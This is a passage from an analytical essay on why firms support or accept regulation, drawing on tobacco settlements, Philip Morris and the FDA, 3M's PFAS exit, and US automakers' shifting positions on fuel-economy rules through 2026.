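In *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, Viscusi and Hersch (2010) see no apparent reason for the companies to have settled. The companies had not lost any state case, and the states had to prove wrongdoing just as individual smokers did. The size of the claims was also open to dispute. Viscusi had estimated that smokers cost governments less than nonsmokers overall, because they die sooner and collect less in pensions. Mississippi called this kind of argument "akin to robbing the graves" of smokers, and the judge in Minnesota barred the companies from making it.

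Investors were more pessimistic about the companies' chances. Bulow and Klemperer calculated the value investors placed on Reynolds's American cigarette business in July 1998. The parent company's shares and debt were worth $13.89 billion. Its stake in the food company Nabisco made up $8.17 billion of that and its foreign tobacco business about $5.70 billion, which left almost nothing for an American business that earned $1.4 billion a year. The parent company's chief executive, Steven Goldstone, had publicly said much the same the previous October.

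The companies' record of beating individual smokers in court gave them little reassurance against the states. A company that faces a thousand unrelated suits can budget for losing a few. If forty states bring the same theory and the same documents, the company may win nearly all the cases or lose enough to go bankrupt. Bulow and Klemperer estimate that the 1997 offer would have cost the companies perhaps 40 percent of what their American cigarette business would have been worth without any lawsuits. But with the lawsuits pending, investors valued that business at about zero, so the offer could still have left the companies better off.

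In exchange for the money, the companies wanted Congress to end the state suits and all class actions and to ban punitive damages for past conduct. Individual smokers could still sue, but the companies would pay them no more than $1 billion a year in total. These terms needed an act of Congress because they would bind people who had not signed the deal.

President Clinton (1997), in *Statement on the Proposed Tobacco Agreement*, credited regulation instead. The FDA had issued a rule in 1996 to keep cigarettes from children, and a federal court in North Carolina had upheld the agency's authority over tobacco in April 1997. Clinton said these victories "drove the tobacco companies to the bargaining table". The regulatory threat probably explains why the offer included FDA authority. But the talks had begun on April 4, about three weeks before the court ruled. The companies also asked for protection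 from plaintiffs and not from the FDA, which suggests that they feared plaintiffs more.

### The Senate bill and the Master Settlement Agreement

Public health groups had mostly stayed out of the negotiations, and many objected to any deal that shielded the companies. David Kessler, who had run the FDA when it issued its rule, said, "I don't want to live in peace with these guys." The Senate's version of the deal, a bill sponsored by John McCain, raised the payments, roughly doubled the penalties for missing targets on youth smoking, and kept the right of individuals and groups to sue. The first version limited what the companies would have to pay in any one year, but later amendments removed the limit. The companies withdrew their support and ran television advertisements attacking the bill as a huge tax increase. It died in the Senate on June 17, 1998.

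Five months later the companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. They had already settled separately with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota, the states closest to a verdict.

| | 1997 offer | 1998 Senate bill | Master Settlement Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368 billion | $516 billion | $206 billion, plus $37 billion to the four other states |
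| Eventual charge per pack | 62 cents | $1.10 | About 35 cents, or 40 with the four other states |
| FDA authority | Yes | Yes, and stronger | None |
| Advertising | Nearly all of it banned | Slightly stricter than the offer | No billboards, cartoons or branded merchandise |
| Penalties if youth smoking stayed high | Yes | About twice as large | None |
| Protection from lawsuits | State suits and class actions ended, yearly payouts limited | State and local suits and *Castano* settled, other suits allowed | State suits only |
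| Industry's response | Proposed it | Defeated it | Signed it |

The companies offered the most when they expected the most protection. When they could get relief only from the states, they paid a little over half as much per pack and conceded nothing on FDA authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco, Opioids, and Global Settlements* (2019) points out that only Congress could have given the agency that power. The companies could still have lobbied for it, but in 1998 they didn't.

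The Senate bill changed both the cost to the companies and the terms on lawsuits, so the vote alone can't show which made them reject it. The figures suggest that the lawsuits were the main reason. By Bulow and Klemperer's method, a charge of $1.10 a pack would have reduced the industry's yearly profit by about $1.6 billion, against $1 billion for the charge in the 1997 offer. The bill's odd tax formula and its penalties would have added something to this. The industry earned $8 billion a year in the United States, so it could have survived the difference, but it was less sure of surviving the lawsuits.

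This suggests that firms facing liability will offer restraint in exchange for legal protection, a pattern that can be tested on other industries. We would expect it only where firms can't get protection without making concessions, as gun makers did when Congress gave them immunity in 2005. We would also expect firms to offer the restraints that cost them least. The cigarette companies agreed to give up Joe Camel and the Marlboro Man on the first day of the 1997 talks. Bulow and Klemperer explain that the companies competed so hard for young smokers, who tend to stay with their first brand, that they spent most of the profit they expected from these customers on winning them. A ban that covered every company would therefore cost shareholders little, and might even save them money.

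By that standard, the Master Settlement Agreement contained little restraint. It limited how companies could advertise cigarettes, but not how many they could make and sell or how much nicotine the cigarettes could contain. Most of its effect on smoking had to come through higher prices.

### Who paid

The states described the payments as damages. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General (1997) announced that the 1997 offer included $50 billion in punitive damages for past violations, on top of more than $300 billion in reimbursements. Bulow and Klemperer found that only $10 billion of the offer was a lump sum from the companies. The other $358 billion was a charge on each future pack, which works like a sales tax.

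Their calculation for the 1997 offer starts with a pack price of about $2, which a charge of 62 cents would raise by 31 percent. Estimates at the time implied that a 10 percent price increase reduces cigarette sales by about 4 percent, so sales would fall by about 12 percent. The industry sold 24 billion packs a year at a profit of about 33 cents each, or $8 billion in total, so it would lose roughly $1 billion in profit. Governments would collect 62 cents on each of the remaining 21 billion packs, or about $13 billion. The companies could therefore hand over $13 billion a year while losing only $1 billion themselves, and smokers would pay the rest.

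The same method, applied to the 35 cents in the Master Settlement Agreement, implies that the companies lose a little under $0.6 billion a year and the states receive nearly $8 billion. These figures assume that the companies pass the whole charge on to buyers and keep the same profit per pack.

A single company could not have raised its prices this way, because smokers would have switched to cheaper brands. Bulow and Klemperer therefore describe the deal as a legal form of price-fixing. They show that a small change would have made it profitable for the industry. If the charge were $1.10 a pack, but each company could keep the charge on a tenth of its old sales, the industry would lose $1.6 billion from lower sales and gain $2.6 billion from the exemption. The plaintiffs would still collect more than under the 1997 terms. An industry can profit from a liability settlement if its customers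 have no part in negotiating it.

New companies threatened the arrangement. They had done nothing for the states to sue over, so they owed no damages, and this would have given them an advantage of up to 40 cents on a pack that cost about 20 cents to make. The agreement dealt with them in several ways:

- Small manufacturers that signed could sell up to 125 percent of their 1997 volume without paying the charge. They could raise their prices along with everyone else and keep the difference.
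- Each state had to pass a law making manufacturers that did not sign put a similar sum per pack into escrow for decades, supposedly to cover future claims. The escrow payments were not tax-deductible, so staying out would cost more than signing.
- A state that failed to pass the law risked losing its entire share of the money. If its courts struck the law down, it could lose up to 65 percent.
- If the large companies still lost more than two percentage points of the market to firms outside the agreement, the states would refund up to about a dollar for every pack lost.

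Liggett argued that its earlier settlements exempted it from the escrow law. Philip Morris bought three of Liggett's declining brands for $300 million, perhaps four times what they were worth, and Liggett signed. Bulow, by then an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, told a meeting of antitrust lawyers that Liggett had essentially blackmailed the others.

The protection from competitors was imperfect. Viscusi and Hersch found that the smallest manufacturers grew from 1.2 percent of the market in 1998 to 8.2 percent in 2005, while a standard index of market concentration hardly moved (from 3,327 to 3,336). This is decent evidence against the worst fears about competition, but it doesn't show that prices stayed competitive.

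The protection from lawsuits disappointed the companies more. After 1998, juries awarded far larger damages against them than they had a few years earlier, including $3 billion and $28 billion to individual smokers and $145 billion to a class of smokers in Florida. The companies appealed, and higher courts overturned the Florida award. Viscusi and Hersch think the settlement itself encouraged the suits, because it made the plaintiffs' lawyers rich and got jurors used to sums in the billions. Minnesota's settlement had also made the companies' documents public, so later plaintiffs could read them for free.

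But the states that had sued the tobacco companies now needed them to stay solvent, an example of policy feedback. Several states had sold bonds backed by their future settlement payments. When an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond in 2003 before it could appeal a verdict, the value of the states' tobacco bonds fell by 20 percent. California canceled a bond sale, and New York had to promise to cover any shortfall itself.

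### Why Philip Morris asked for FDA regulation

In February 2000 Philip Morris decided to seek FDA regulation, which it was still fighting before the Supreme Court. The next month the Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency authority over tobacco. Although the ruling made regulation less of a threat, the company kept asking for it for nine years. Its competitors were baffled, and *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009) quotes a veteran lobbyist for one of them as saying, "I find their positions to be nuts."

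The best evidence about the company's reasons comes from its own files, which the lawsuits had made public. McDaniel and Malone (2005) searched them for *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* and found that the company thought its bad image was hurting its share price, its political influence and its employees' morale. It hoped that regulation would improve its position in court and make it look like a responsible maker of a risky product, sold to adults who had chosen the risk. A summary of the research from the University of California, San Francisco, *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image*, adds that the company wanted to divide public health groups and set itself apart from other cigarette makers. Philip Morris's own polling found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe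 cigarettes could be safe.

Image and liability were hard to separate inside the company. *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012) reports that Mike Szymanczyk, who became chief executive in late 1997, concluded from the state Medicaid suits that the company was "out of alignment with society's expectations". He set up a task force to work out what good the company did for society. It considered an apology for the past and a promise to benefit future generations. After nine months of meetings, in which the question "Why do we exist?" came up at one point, senior management settled on returns to shareholders.

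The clearest sign that liability mattered to Philip Morris is that it would not support an FDA bill without federal pre-emption of some damage claims under state law. When a draft in 2000 left this out, the company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told congressional staff that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill the bill and any other like it. Glantz and colleagues cite a 1998 company legal paper under which the government would have been responsible for informing consumers about the inherent risks of smoking. They read this as a plan to shift liability, much as the warning labels had done.

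Philip Morris also had a commercial reason to support the bill. It had about half the market, and rules that make it harder to advertise or introduce products tend to preserve existing market shares. One critic told the Senate that the bill should be called the "Marlboro Protection Act". This commercial motive explains why the other manufacturers disagreed with Philip Morris better than liability does, since they faced many of the same lawsuits. Reynolds faced more suits from individual smokers than Philip Morris did, so if liability had been the only consideration, it should have been just as eager for the bill.

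Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, with Philip Morris's support. It allowed the FDA to:

- set standards for what cigarettes may contain, and order companies to reduce nicotine and harmful ingredients;
- review new products before they go on sale;
- restrict advertising, and put its 1996 rules on marketing to young people into effect;
- require large graphic warnings.

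The Act forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes, require a prescription for them or reduce their nicotine to zero. Products already on the market by February 15, 2007 did not need the agency's approval. The Act banned fruit and candy flavors but not menthol, which Glantz and colleagues say was in about 70 percent of the cigarettes that African Americans smoked. States could no longer set their own product standards, though they gained more freedom to regulate advertising.

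Philip Morris supported the Act without getting the protection from lawsuits that Scruggs had demanded, which counts against the simplest version of the pattern. The Act expressly leaves companies' liability under state product-liability law unchanged. Philip Morris may have decided that "FDA regulated" would help with juries even without formal immunity, or its reputation and market share may have been reason enough by 2009. Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued within months to overturn the Act's marketing limits, but Philip Morris did not join them.

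The FDA has since proposed to use the two strongest powers that the Act left it. Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, had supported the Act but opposed both proposals. In April 2022 the agency proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes, and Altria answered that prohibition would drive smokers to illegal sellers. The Biden administration postponed the decision, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Earlier that month, shortly before Biden left office, the FDA had proposed to limit nicotine to 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, which would make cigarettes minimally addictive or nonaddictive. Altria has argued that this limit would amount to a ban. A firm's support for giving a regulator authority is therefore weak evidence that it will accept a particular limit.

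### 3M and the end of a product

3M, an American manufacturer, went further than any cigarette maker when it decided to stop making PFAS, a family of thousands of fluorine compounds used in stain repellents, firefighting foam and electronics. 3M had pioneered these compounds. Their strong chemical bonds make them useful but also mean that they hardly break down in soil, water or the human body. In 2000, under pressure from the EPA, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, the compound in its Scotchgard fabric protector, but it continued to sell other PFAS. In December 2022 it announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025.

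By then thousands of plaintiffs, including cities whose drinking water contained the chemicals, had sued 3M and other manufacturers. In June 2023, as the first trial over a city's water was about to begin, 3M agreed to pay American water systems at least $10.3 billion. Its PFAS business had sales of about $1.3 billion a year and earned about 16 percent of that, or some $200 million, before interest, taxes and depreciation. The settlement with the water systems alone therefore equaled about fifty years of earnings from the business.

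Under the decision rule, damages that a company owes whether or not it stops production, such as those for past pollution, don't affect its choice. Liability gives it a reason to stop when each additional year of production creates new claims. Likewise, damages that an AI developer owes over an old model need not make its next one less profitable. 3M's lawsuits were mostly about old pollution, but the company could see from them what future claims might cost.

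3M faced other pressures besides liability. Its announcement cited tightening regulation and customers' growing interest in alternatives, and European governments were preparing a broad restriction on PFAS. It was also giving up little, since these chemicals brought in about 4 percent of its sales. Hoechst had left the CFC market early for much the same reason. Chemours, the DuPont spinoff, faced many of the same suits as 3M and joined DuPont and another successor company in a $1.185 billion settlement with water systems that same June. But Chemours kept making PFAS, which are central to its business.

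3M's exit also differs from support for restraint because it did not bind other manufacturers, and customers could still buy the chemicals from them. The cigarette companies had insisted on terms that covered their competitors because they planned to stay in business and needed everyone's prices to rise together. A firm that is leaving the market does not need its competitors' prices to rise, so it has less reason to ask for a law.

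## Automakers as a case for market advantage and uniform rules

A company that is staying in its market can benefit from a costly rule if the rule costs competitors more, or if it replaces state rules that would have cost more to follow. Carmakers are a good test of both ideas because they have repeatedly changed sides on exhaust and fuel economy rules since the 1960s. Their record is good evidence that they wanted uniform rules, and weaker evidence that they wanted to burden their competitors.

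### How a costly rule can pay

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that governments, unlike companies, can compel people, and that an industry with enough political influence can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product, or fix prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer controlling entry to receiving cash, because new firms would soon arrive to share the cash. The federal board that regulated airlines, for example, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

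Stigler's main statistical evidence concerned the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the railroads' average haul was long (which made trucks less of a threat), and where the roads were good. These factors account for about half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railroads' interests evidently mattered, but so did the condition of the roads, which is a good public reason to limit heavy trucks.

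So "as a rule" was too strong, and a retrospective in ProMarket lists the phrase first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a less absolute version proposed by Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist. A rule that improves health or safety can also favor large companies, because they can spread its fixed costs over more sales. Established drug companies can meet drug testing requirements more easily than small ones, and many small banks closed or were sold after the financial reforms of 2010.

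Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* offered an explanation in 1983 of how a rule that enriches a few companies gets through a legislature. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for a federal council on prices, and had expected companies to welcome help in getting rid of the costly ones, but some were afraid of losing them. Yandle compared these companies to the bootleggers who gain customers when a state closes its bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the closing law on moral grounds, an argument the bootleggers could hardly make themselves. On this theory, a company's support for a rule is little evidence of whether the rule is good, because the moral argument for it may still be right.

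*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can profit by making its competitors' expenses rise. A company that tries to ruin its competitors by cutting prices loses money now in the hope of making it back later. If it can raise their costs instead, they cut production, the market price goes up, and the company profits right away. Salop and Scheffman mention that a mandatory product standard may exclude competitors and cost the company that wanted it almost nothing.

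A lead over competitors is not enough, however. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, show that a group of firms gains from a rule only if the market price rises by more than the group's own average cost. If all the firms respond to prices equally strongly, the price rise is

increase in marginal cost, averaged by market share ÷ (1 + elasticity of demand ÷ elasticity of supply).

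Marginal cost is the cost of making one more car, and elasticity is how strongly buyers or producers respond to a change in price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fuel economy rule adds $500 to the cost of a car at an efficient company and $1,500 at a laggard, and that each has half the market. The average increase is $1,000. How much of it the companies can pass on depends on the buyers:

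| How strongly buyers respond to price | Price rise | Efficient company, per car | Laggard, per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $1,000 | Gains $500 | Loses $500 |
| Half as strongly as producers | $667 | Gains $167 | Loses $833 |
| As strongly as producers | $500 | Breaks even | Loses $1,000 |

The efficient company does $1,000 better than the laggard in every row, but in the last row it has no reason to ask for the rule. Many people who want a new car can keep their old one for another year, so even an efficient carmaker may reasonably expect to lose from a strict standard.

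Salop and colleagues also warned that there was little evidence of companies obtaining regulation for this reason alone, and that a rule can benefit both consumers and some producers. Their condition is therefore most useful for ruling out the motive. If a rule could not have raised the price by more than it raised a company's own costs, the company must have supported it for some other reason.

### Why one rule may be better than none

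A carmaker may also want a national rule even if it gains no advantage over competitors. It designs a model years before selling it and hopes to sell the same car everywhere. If some states set stricter limits than others, it has to build two versions, build every car to the strictest limit, or manage which models its dealers can sell in each state.

The decision rule set out earlier shows how large this effect can be. With profits of 100 under no rule and 80 under a moderate one, the firm opposed the moderate rule until the chance of a harsher one reached 25 percent. If conflicting state rules cut the 100 to 85, the firm accepts the moderate national rule even with no threat of a harsher one, because spending 5 on opposition would leave it with 80, the same as under the rule. If the states then lose their power to regulate, profits without a national rule return to 100 and the firm opposes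 the rule again.

A company with this motive will insist on pre-emption, meaning a national law that displaces state laws on the same matter, because otherwise the national rule is just one more rule to follow. Some AI developers have asked for pre-emption too. But it also appeals to companies that want hardly any regulation, since a weak national law can eliminate strong state ones. A request for "one national standard" therefore doesn't show how strict a standard the company wants.

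The two motives can combine. Vormedal and Meckling give the example of German carmakers in the 1980s, which had to fit catalytic converters to the cars they sold at home. The carmakers then lobbied for Europe-wide pollution rules so that they could sell one kind of car and their competitors would face the same costs.

### From smog to fuel economy

California, which had the worst smog in the country, required exhaust controls on new cars from the 1966 model year. Other states, including New York, were considering their own rules. American carmakers had been resisting federal standards but dropped their opposition in 1965. Congress passed a law that year that led to national exhaust limits for 1968 models. The law did not settle whether states could set stricter limits, and the companies pressed for federal pre-emption of state rules. The Air Quality Act of 1967 mostly granted this. It barred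 states from setting their own standards for new cars, except for California, which could still apply to the federal government for a waiver. In 1977 Congress allowed other states to copy California's standards, but not to write their own. Carmakers have therefore had to plan for at most two sets of rules.

In the 1960s the automakers seem to have wanted uniform rules rather than an advantage over competitors. General Motors (GM), Ford and Chrysler dominated the market, and there is little sign that any of them expected the others to find exhaust controls much harder. They also learned that accepting a regulator can lead to stricter rules. In 1970 Congress used its new role to demand cuts of about 90 percent in the main pollutants within roughly five years, over the companies' opposition. Oil executives later feared that a mild methane rule would lead to a harsh one, and the automakers' experience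 was a precedent for this.

Congress added fuel economy standards in 1975, after an oil embargo. The Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) program requires the vehicles a company sells to average a set number of miles per gallon (mpg). A company can sell inefficient pickup trucks if it sells enough efficient cars to balance them. For most of the program's history, a company that fell short paid a penalty. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the standards.

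Carmakers disliked the program partly because it asked them to sell cars their customers didn't want. Yandle complained in 1983 that price controls had kept gasoline cheap, so buyers wanted large cars while the law made the companies push small ones. A gasoline tax would have changed what people wanted to buy, whereas a fuel economy standard leaves manufacturers to persuade buyers, or to lower the price of small cars and raise the price of large ones.

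For many years the companies kept fuel economy standards from rising much, but in 2007 they lost. Congress was considering a target of at least 35 mpg by 2020, which the companies' trade association, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, at first opposed outright. In the last months before the vote, the association and the three Detroit companies proposed a slower timetable and only 30 mpg for light trucks. By then Congress no longer needed their agreement. Vormedal and Meckling report that legislators were not interested, and the 35 mpg target became law.

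### The agreements of 2009 and 2011

Two years later the companies accepted more than Congress had imposed on them. In May 2009 the Detroit three and seven foreign carmakers agreed to President Obama's goal of 35.5 mpg by 2016, four years earlier than the deadline in the 2007 law. In 2011 carmakers publicly supported 54.5 mpg by 2025. (These official figures come from laboratory tests and include various credits, so they are much higher than what drivers get on the road.)

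Since 2007, GM and Chrysler had come close to bankruptcy, and President George W. Bush had given the industry a $13.4 billion rescue that Congress had not supported. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases, which for a car mostly means regulating how much fuel it burns. California was seeking a waiver for its own greenhouse gas limits, and thirteen states and the District of Columbia were ready to adopt them, which would have split the American car market in two.

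The 2009 agreement removed this last danger without a new law. California agreed to treat cars that met the federal standards as meeting its own, and the carmakers dropped their lawsuits against it. The companies accepted stricter requirements in exchange for a single standard through 2016.

Vormedal and Meckling classify the carmakers' support as strategic. The companies still made their money from gasoline engines, most had not launched an electric car, and their products gave them no reason to want a 54.5 mpg standard. This classification seems right, though it is hard to say how much each pressure contributed. The threat of a divided market applied to all the carmakers, but the bailout can't be the whole explanation, because Ford and the foreign companies accepted the same terms without taking rescue money.

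The desire to raise rivals' costs explains very little here, because companies with very different fleets signed together, including some that must have expected the standards to cost them more than they would cost their competitors.

### The split of 2019

The carmakers split when the threat of regulation weakened. In 2018 the Trump administration announced plans to relax the Obama-era standards and try to end California's right to set its own. The Detroit companies supported some relaxation because some of them were struggling to meet the schedule. But Trump's proposal went further than most of the industry wanted. Carmakers had to sell efficient cars in Europe, Japan and China anyway, so a drastic rollback in the United States would save them less than it might seem. The proposal also led California to sue, which meant years of uncertainty about which rules would apply.

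In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen made a deal with California's air regulator to keep cutting their cars' emissions at close to the Obama-era pace. GM, Chrysler, Toyota, Nissan and Hyundai joined the court case on the Trump administration's side and argued for a single national program.

If companies support rules that burden their competitors, the ones with the most efficient cars should have sided with California. Vormedal and Meckling give the average fuel economy that each company's fleet had reached by 2021, using EPA figures:

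| Company | Fleet average (mpg) | Side in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan | 29.2 | Federal rollback |
| Hyundai | 29.0 | Federal rollback |
| Honda | 29.0 | California |
| BMW | 26.2 | California |
| Toyota | 26.1 | Federal rollback |
| Volkswagen | 25.9 | California |
| Ford | 22.7 | California |
| GM | 21.6 | Federal rollback |
| Chrysler | 21.0 | Federal rollback |

The prediction does poorly. It is right for Honda, BMW, Volkswagen, GM and Chrysler, but wrong for Nissan, Hyundai, Toyota and Ford. The companies that made a deal with California have a simple average of 26.0 mpg, against 25.4 for those that backed the rollback.

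Vormedal and Meckling attribute most of the exceptions to politics. The White House had pressured the companies, and some feared that Trump would impose trade sanctions on the vehicles and parts they imported. On this view, Nissan, Hyundai and Toyota backed the rollback strategically. This may well be true, but BMW, Volkswagen and Honda also imported vehicles and parts, and made the deal with California anyway. A theory is also difficult to refute if it uses commercial interest to explain the cases that fit and political pressure to explain those that don't.

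The commercial explanation might still hold under a better measure than average fuel economy. Each company's target depends on the size of the vehicles it sells, so a maker of pickup trucks gets a lower target than a maker of small cars. A company's commercial interest depends on how far it is from its own target and how much it would cost to get there, and a fleet average measures neither. Vormedal and Meckling cite industry analysts who thought that the companies on California's side had put more money and effort into fuel economy than their American competitors. That could explain why Ford sided with California even though its fleet was only about one mpg better than GM's.

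The desire for uniform rules also explains some of what both groups did. The companies on the federal side said they wanted one national program. The four that made a deal with California promised to meet its terms nationwide, which let them build one set of cars and protected them if California won in court. The two groups seem to have disagreed as much about which rule would survive as about which they preferred.

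Shortly after Trump lost the 2020 election, GM withdrew its support for the rollback, returned to supporting the Obama-era target, and said it would work with California and President-elect Biden. GM had one of the least efficient fleets in the industry and could not have changed its cars in a few weeks, so the reversal reflected only its changed expectations about the next government.

### The rollback of 2025 and 2026

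Under Biden, NHTSA raised the standards by 8 percent a year for 2024 and 2025 models and 10 percent for 2026, to an average of about 49 mpg. In 2023 it proposed further increases of 2 percent a year for cars and 4 percent for light trucks. The milder final version, issued in June 2024, required no increase for light trucks in 2027 and 2028 and 2 percent a year after that, for an overall average of about 50.4 mpg in 2031. The car-trade outlet CBT News reported that carmakers praised the change, since the original proposal might have cost them $14 billion.

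A year later, carmakers considered the standards they had praised unworkable. The trade group for the three Detroit companies said in June 2025 that "real regulatory relief is needed", and Stellantis, which now owns Chrysler, called the rules "out of sync with the current market reality". Americans were buying fewer electric cars than the companies had planned for. But carmakers could also now compare the final rule with the weaker rules a friendly administration might give them, instead of the harsher proposal they had compared it with in 2024.

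The pressures that had produced the agreements of 2009 and 2011 then disappeared one after another, with the penalties among the first to go. Claims Journal's *US Declares Biden Fuel Economy Rules Exceeded Legal Authority* (2025) notes that GM had paid $128.2 million for missing the standards in 2016 and 2017. Senate Republicans proposed eliminating such penalties, and Stellantis and the Detroit trade group endorsed the proposal. The budget law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025, set the penalty at zero. Companies could then miss the standards without paying, so the standards were hardly binding and the fuel economy program was barely restraint in the sense used here.

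California lost its authority in the same months. The Biden administration had given it a waiver for a rule requiring every new car sold in the state from 2035 to be electric, hydrogen-powered or a plug-in hybrid. Several other states had adopted the rule. Congress voted in May 2025 to revoke the waiver, Trump signed the measure in June, and California and other states sued the same day. The carmakers' trade association, which had reorganized as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, had lobbied for the revocation. GM welcomed it and said it had long wanted one national standard.

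GM had said much the same in 2019, and the industry had asked for pre-emption in 1967. Carmakers' support for a single national rule is the most consistent position in the record. They have held it under presidents who were tightening the standards and presidents who were loosening them, which suggests that the preference is sincere. Their views on how strict the rule should be have changed with the government.

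Next, the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, a final rule of February 18, 2026, withdrew the agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public and repealed all the vehicle standards based on it. Carmakers had accepted a fuel economy deal in 2009 knowing that the EPA could regulate them if they refused. If the repeal survives in court, a later administration will have to rebuild the legal case before it can make the same threat.

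NHTSA had meanwhile declared in June 2025 that its predecessors had broken the law by considering electric vehicles when they set the standards. This legal point had large consequences, because including electric cars makes a much higher average look feasible. In December the agency proposed raising the standards by only 0.25 percent a year. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), the final rule signed on September 25, also rewrote the standards for model years back to 2022. The agency expects it to produce an average of 34.9 mpg in 2031. According to the Associated Press report *Trump admin lowers fuel economy standards. Detroit automakers welcome change* (2026), the average for 2024 models was 30.1 mpg, and Ford, GM and Stellantis approved of the new rule.

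The government presented the rule as a benefit to consumers. In *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize "Freedom Means Affordable Cars" Initiative*, the US Department of Transportation promised that the average price of a new car would fall by $1,300. But in its own analysis, the department estimated that buyers would spend over $1,600 more on fuel over the life of the vehicle. Buyers would therefore spend somewhat more overall, while manufacturers would have a cheaper product to sell.

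California, New York and about two dozen other states, cities and counties sued in October. On November 2 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked the court to reject their arguments (Shepardson, 2026, *Automakers back Trump administration's rollback of US fuel economy rules*). "Automakers require certainty and stability in the standards," the group wrote, warning that striking down the new standards would disrupt planning for hundreds of models. With the penalty at zero, the companies could presumably ignore the old standards if the court restored them. But they may not want to break the law openly, and a later Congress could bring the penalty back.

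Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen are all on the member list accompanying the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Regulatory Comments*. Seven years after the four companies made a separate deal with California, their association was in court against the state. Ford had welcomed the rollback in its own name. Under Drahos's approach, which treats a silent company as holding its association's position, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen also count as supporters. However, an association's filing doesn't prove what each member privately wants, and Honda or BMW may have been less enthusiastic than GM.

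The American Petroleum Institute also filed a brief supporting the government, saying the new standards would not force people to buy more fuel-efficient vehicles than they would choose. The Department of Transportation expects the rule to increase gasoline consumption by 121 billion gallons through 2050. Yandle's theory evidently applies to repealing rules as well as making them, since officials argued for affordable cars and an industry that stood to sell more gasoline supported them.

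### Why carmakers didn't defend the rule

Makers of air conditioners and refrigerators had rebuilt their factories for newer refrigerants, and in 2026 they sued to stop a similar relaxation of rules. Carmakers had also spent heavily, especially on electric cars, to meet stricter rules, so policy feedback might have led them to defend the limits too.

The difference is probably how profitable the old product remained. Gasoline cars and trucks still made money, while many electric models did not. A weaker standard reduced the value of a carmaker's investment in batteries but let it sell more of the gasoline vehicles that were paying for that investment. Yandle anticipated something like this in 1983, when he wrote that companies seek rules to fit the prices they expect and may lose interest in those rules when prices turn out differently.

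Tesla is the exception that fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. It makes only electric cars, so it easily beats any fleet-average standard, and it earns money by selling its surplus credits to companies that fall short. A strict standard therefore raises its competitors' costs, and some of that money goes to Tesla. In 2025 Tesla asked the EPA to keep its greenhouse gas finding, and it does not appear on the Alliance's member list. That December, NHTSA proposed ending credit trading between manufacturers, according to H2FCP's *NHTSA Proposed Rule Light Duty Vehicle Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards*, a summary from a hydrogen industry group. This would remove the most direct way for an efficient company to profit from a strict rule.

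For companies that make both kinds of car, the advantage over competitors was too small or too uncertain to keep their support once the threat had gone. GM's positions follow the threat closely:

| Period | Federal policy | California's authority | GM's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Congress raising the standard | Waiting for a waiver | Opposed, then sought weaker terms |
| 2009–11 | Obama raising it | Ready to set its own limits | Accepted, then publicly supported |
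| 2018–20 | Trump lowering it | Under federal attack | Backed the lower standard |
| After the 2020 election | Biden expected to raise it | Expected to recover | Backed the Obama-era target |
| 2025–26 | Trump lowering it | Revoked | Welcomed the lower standard |

GM invested in new technology throughout these years, but it switched sides each time the government changed. A threat can secure a company's agreement, and the fuel economy deals of 2009 and 2011 influenced car design for years afterward. But developing a car takes longer than a presidential term, and support for the 2025 target had begun to disappear seven years before the deadline. If a later administration restored the penalties and California's authority, GM would probably accept a stricter standard again, at least until the next election.

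## Nuclear power and chemicals as cases for crisis and lost trust

An election removed the regulatory threat to carmakers within weeks, but elections can't restore an industry's reputation. If a disaster makes people distrust every company in an industry, the companies may want outside rules whoever is in office. In the best-known examples, the nuclear and chemical industries each set up a program to police themselves after a notorious accident. American chemical companies also backed a treaty that let international inspectors into their plants.

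### Why one company's accident hurts the others

Neighbors, customers and legislators can't easily see how carefully a company runs a plant, so they judge the plant partly by what happens at similar ones. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, compare an industry's reputation to a fishery, which all the boats depend on and any of them can ruin. They cite earlier research in which one drug company's recall lowered the share prices of 50 competitors by about 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more than the recalling company's. The first chairman of the nuclear industry's safety institute said of his own industry, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

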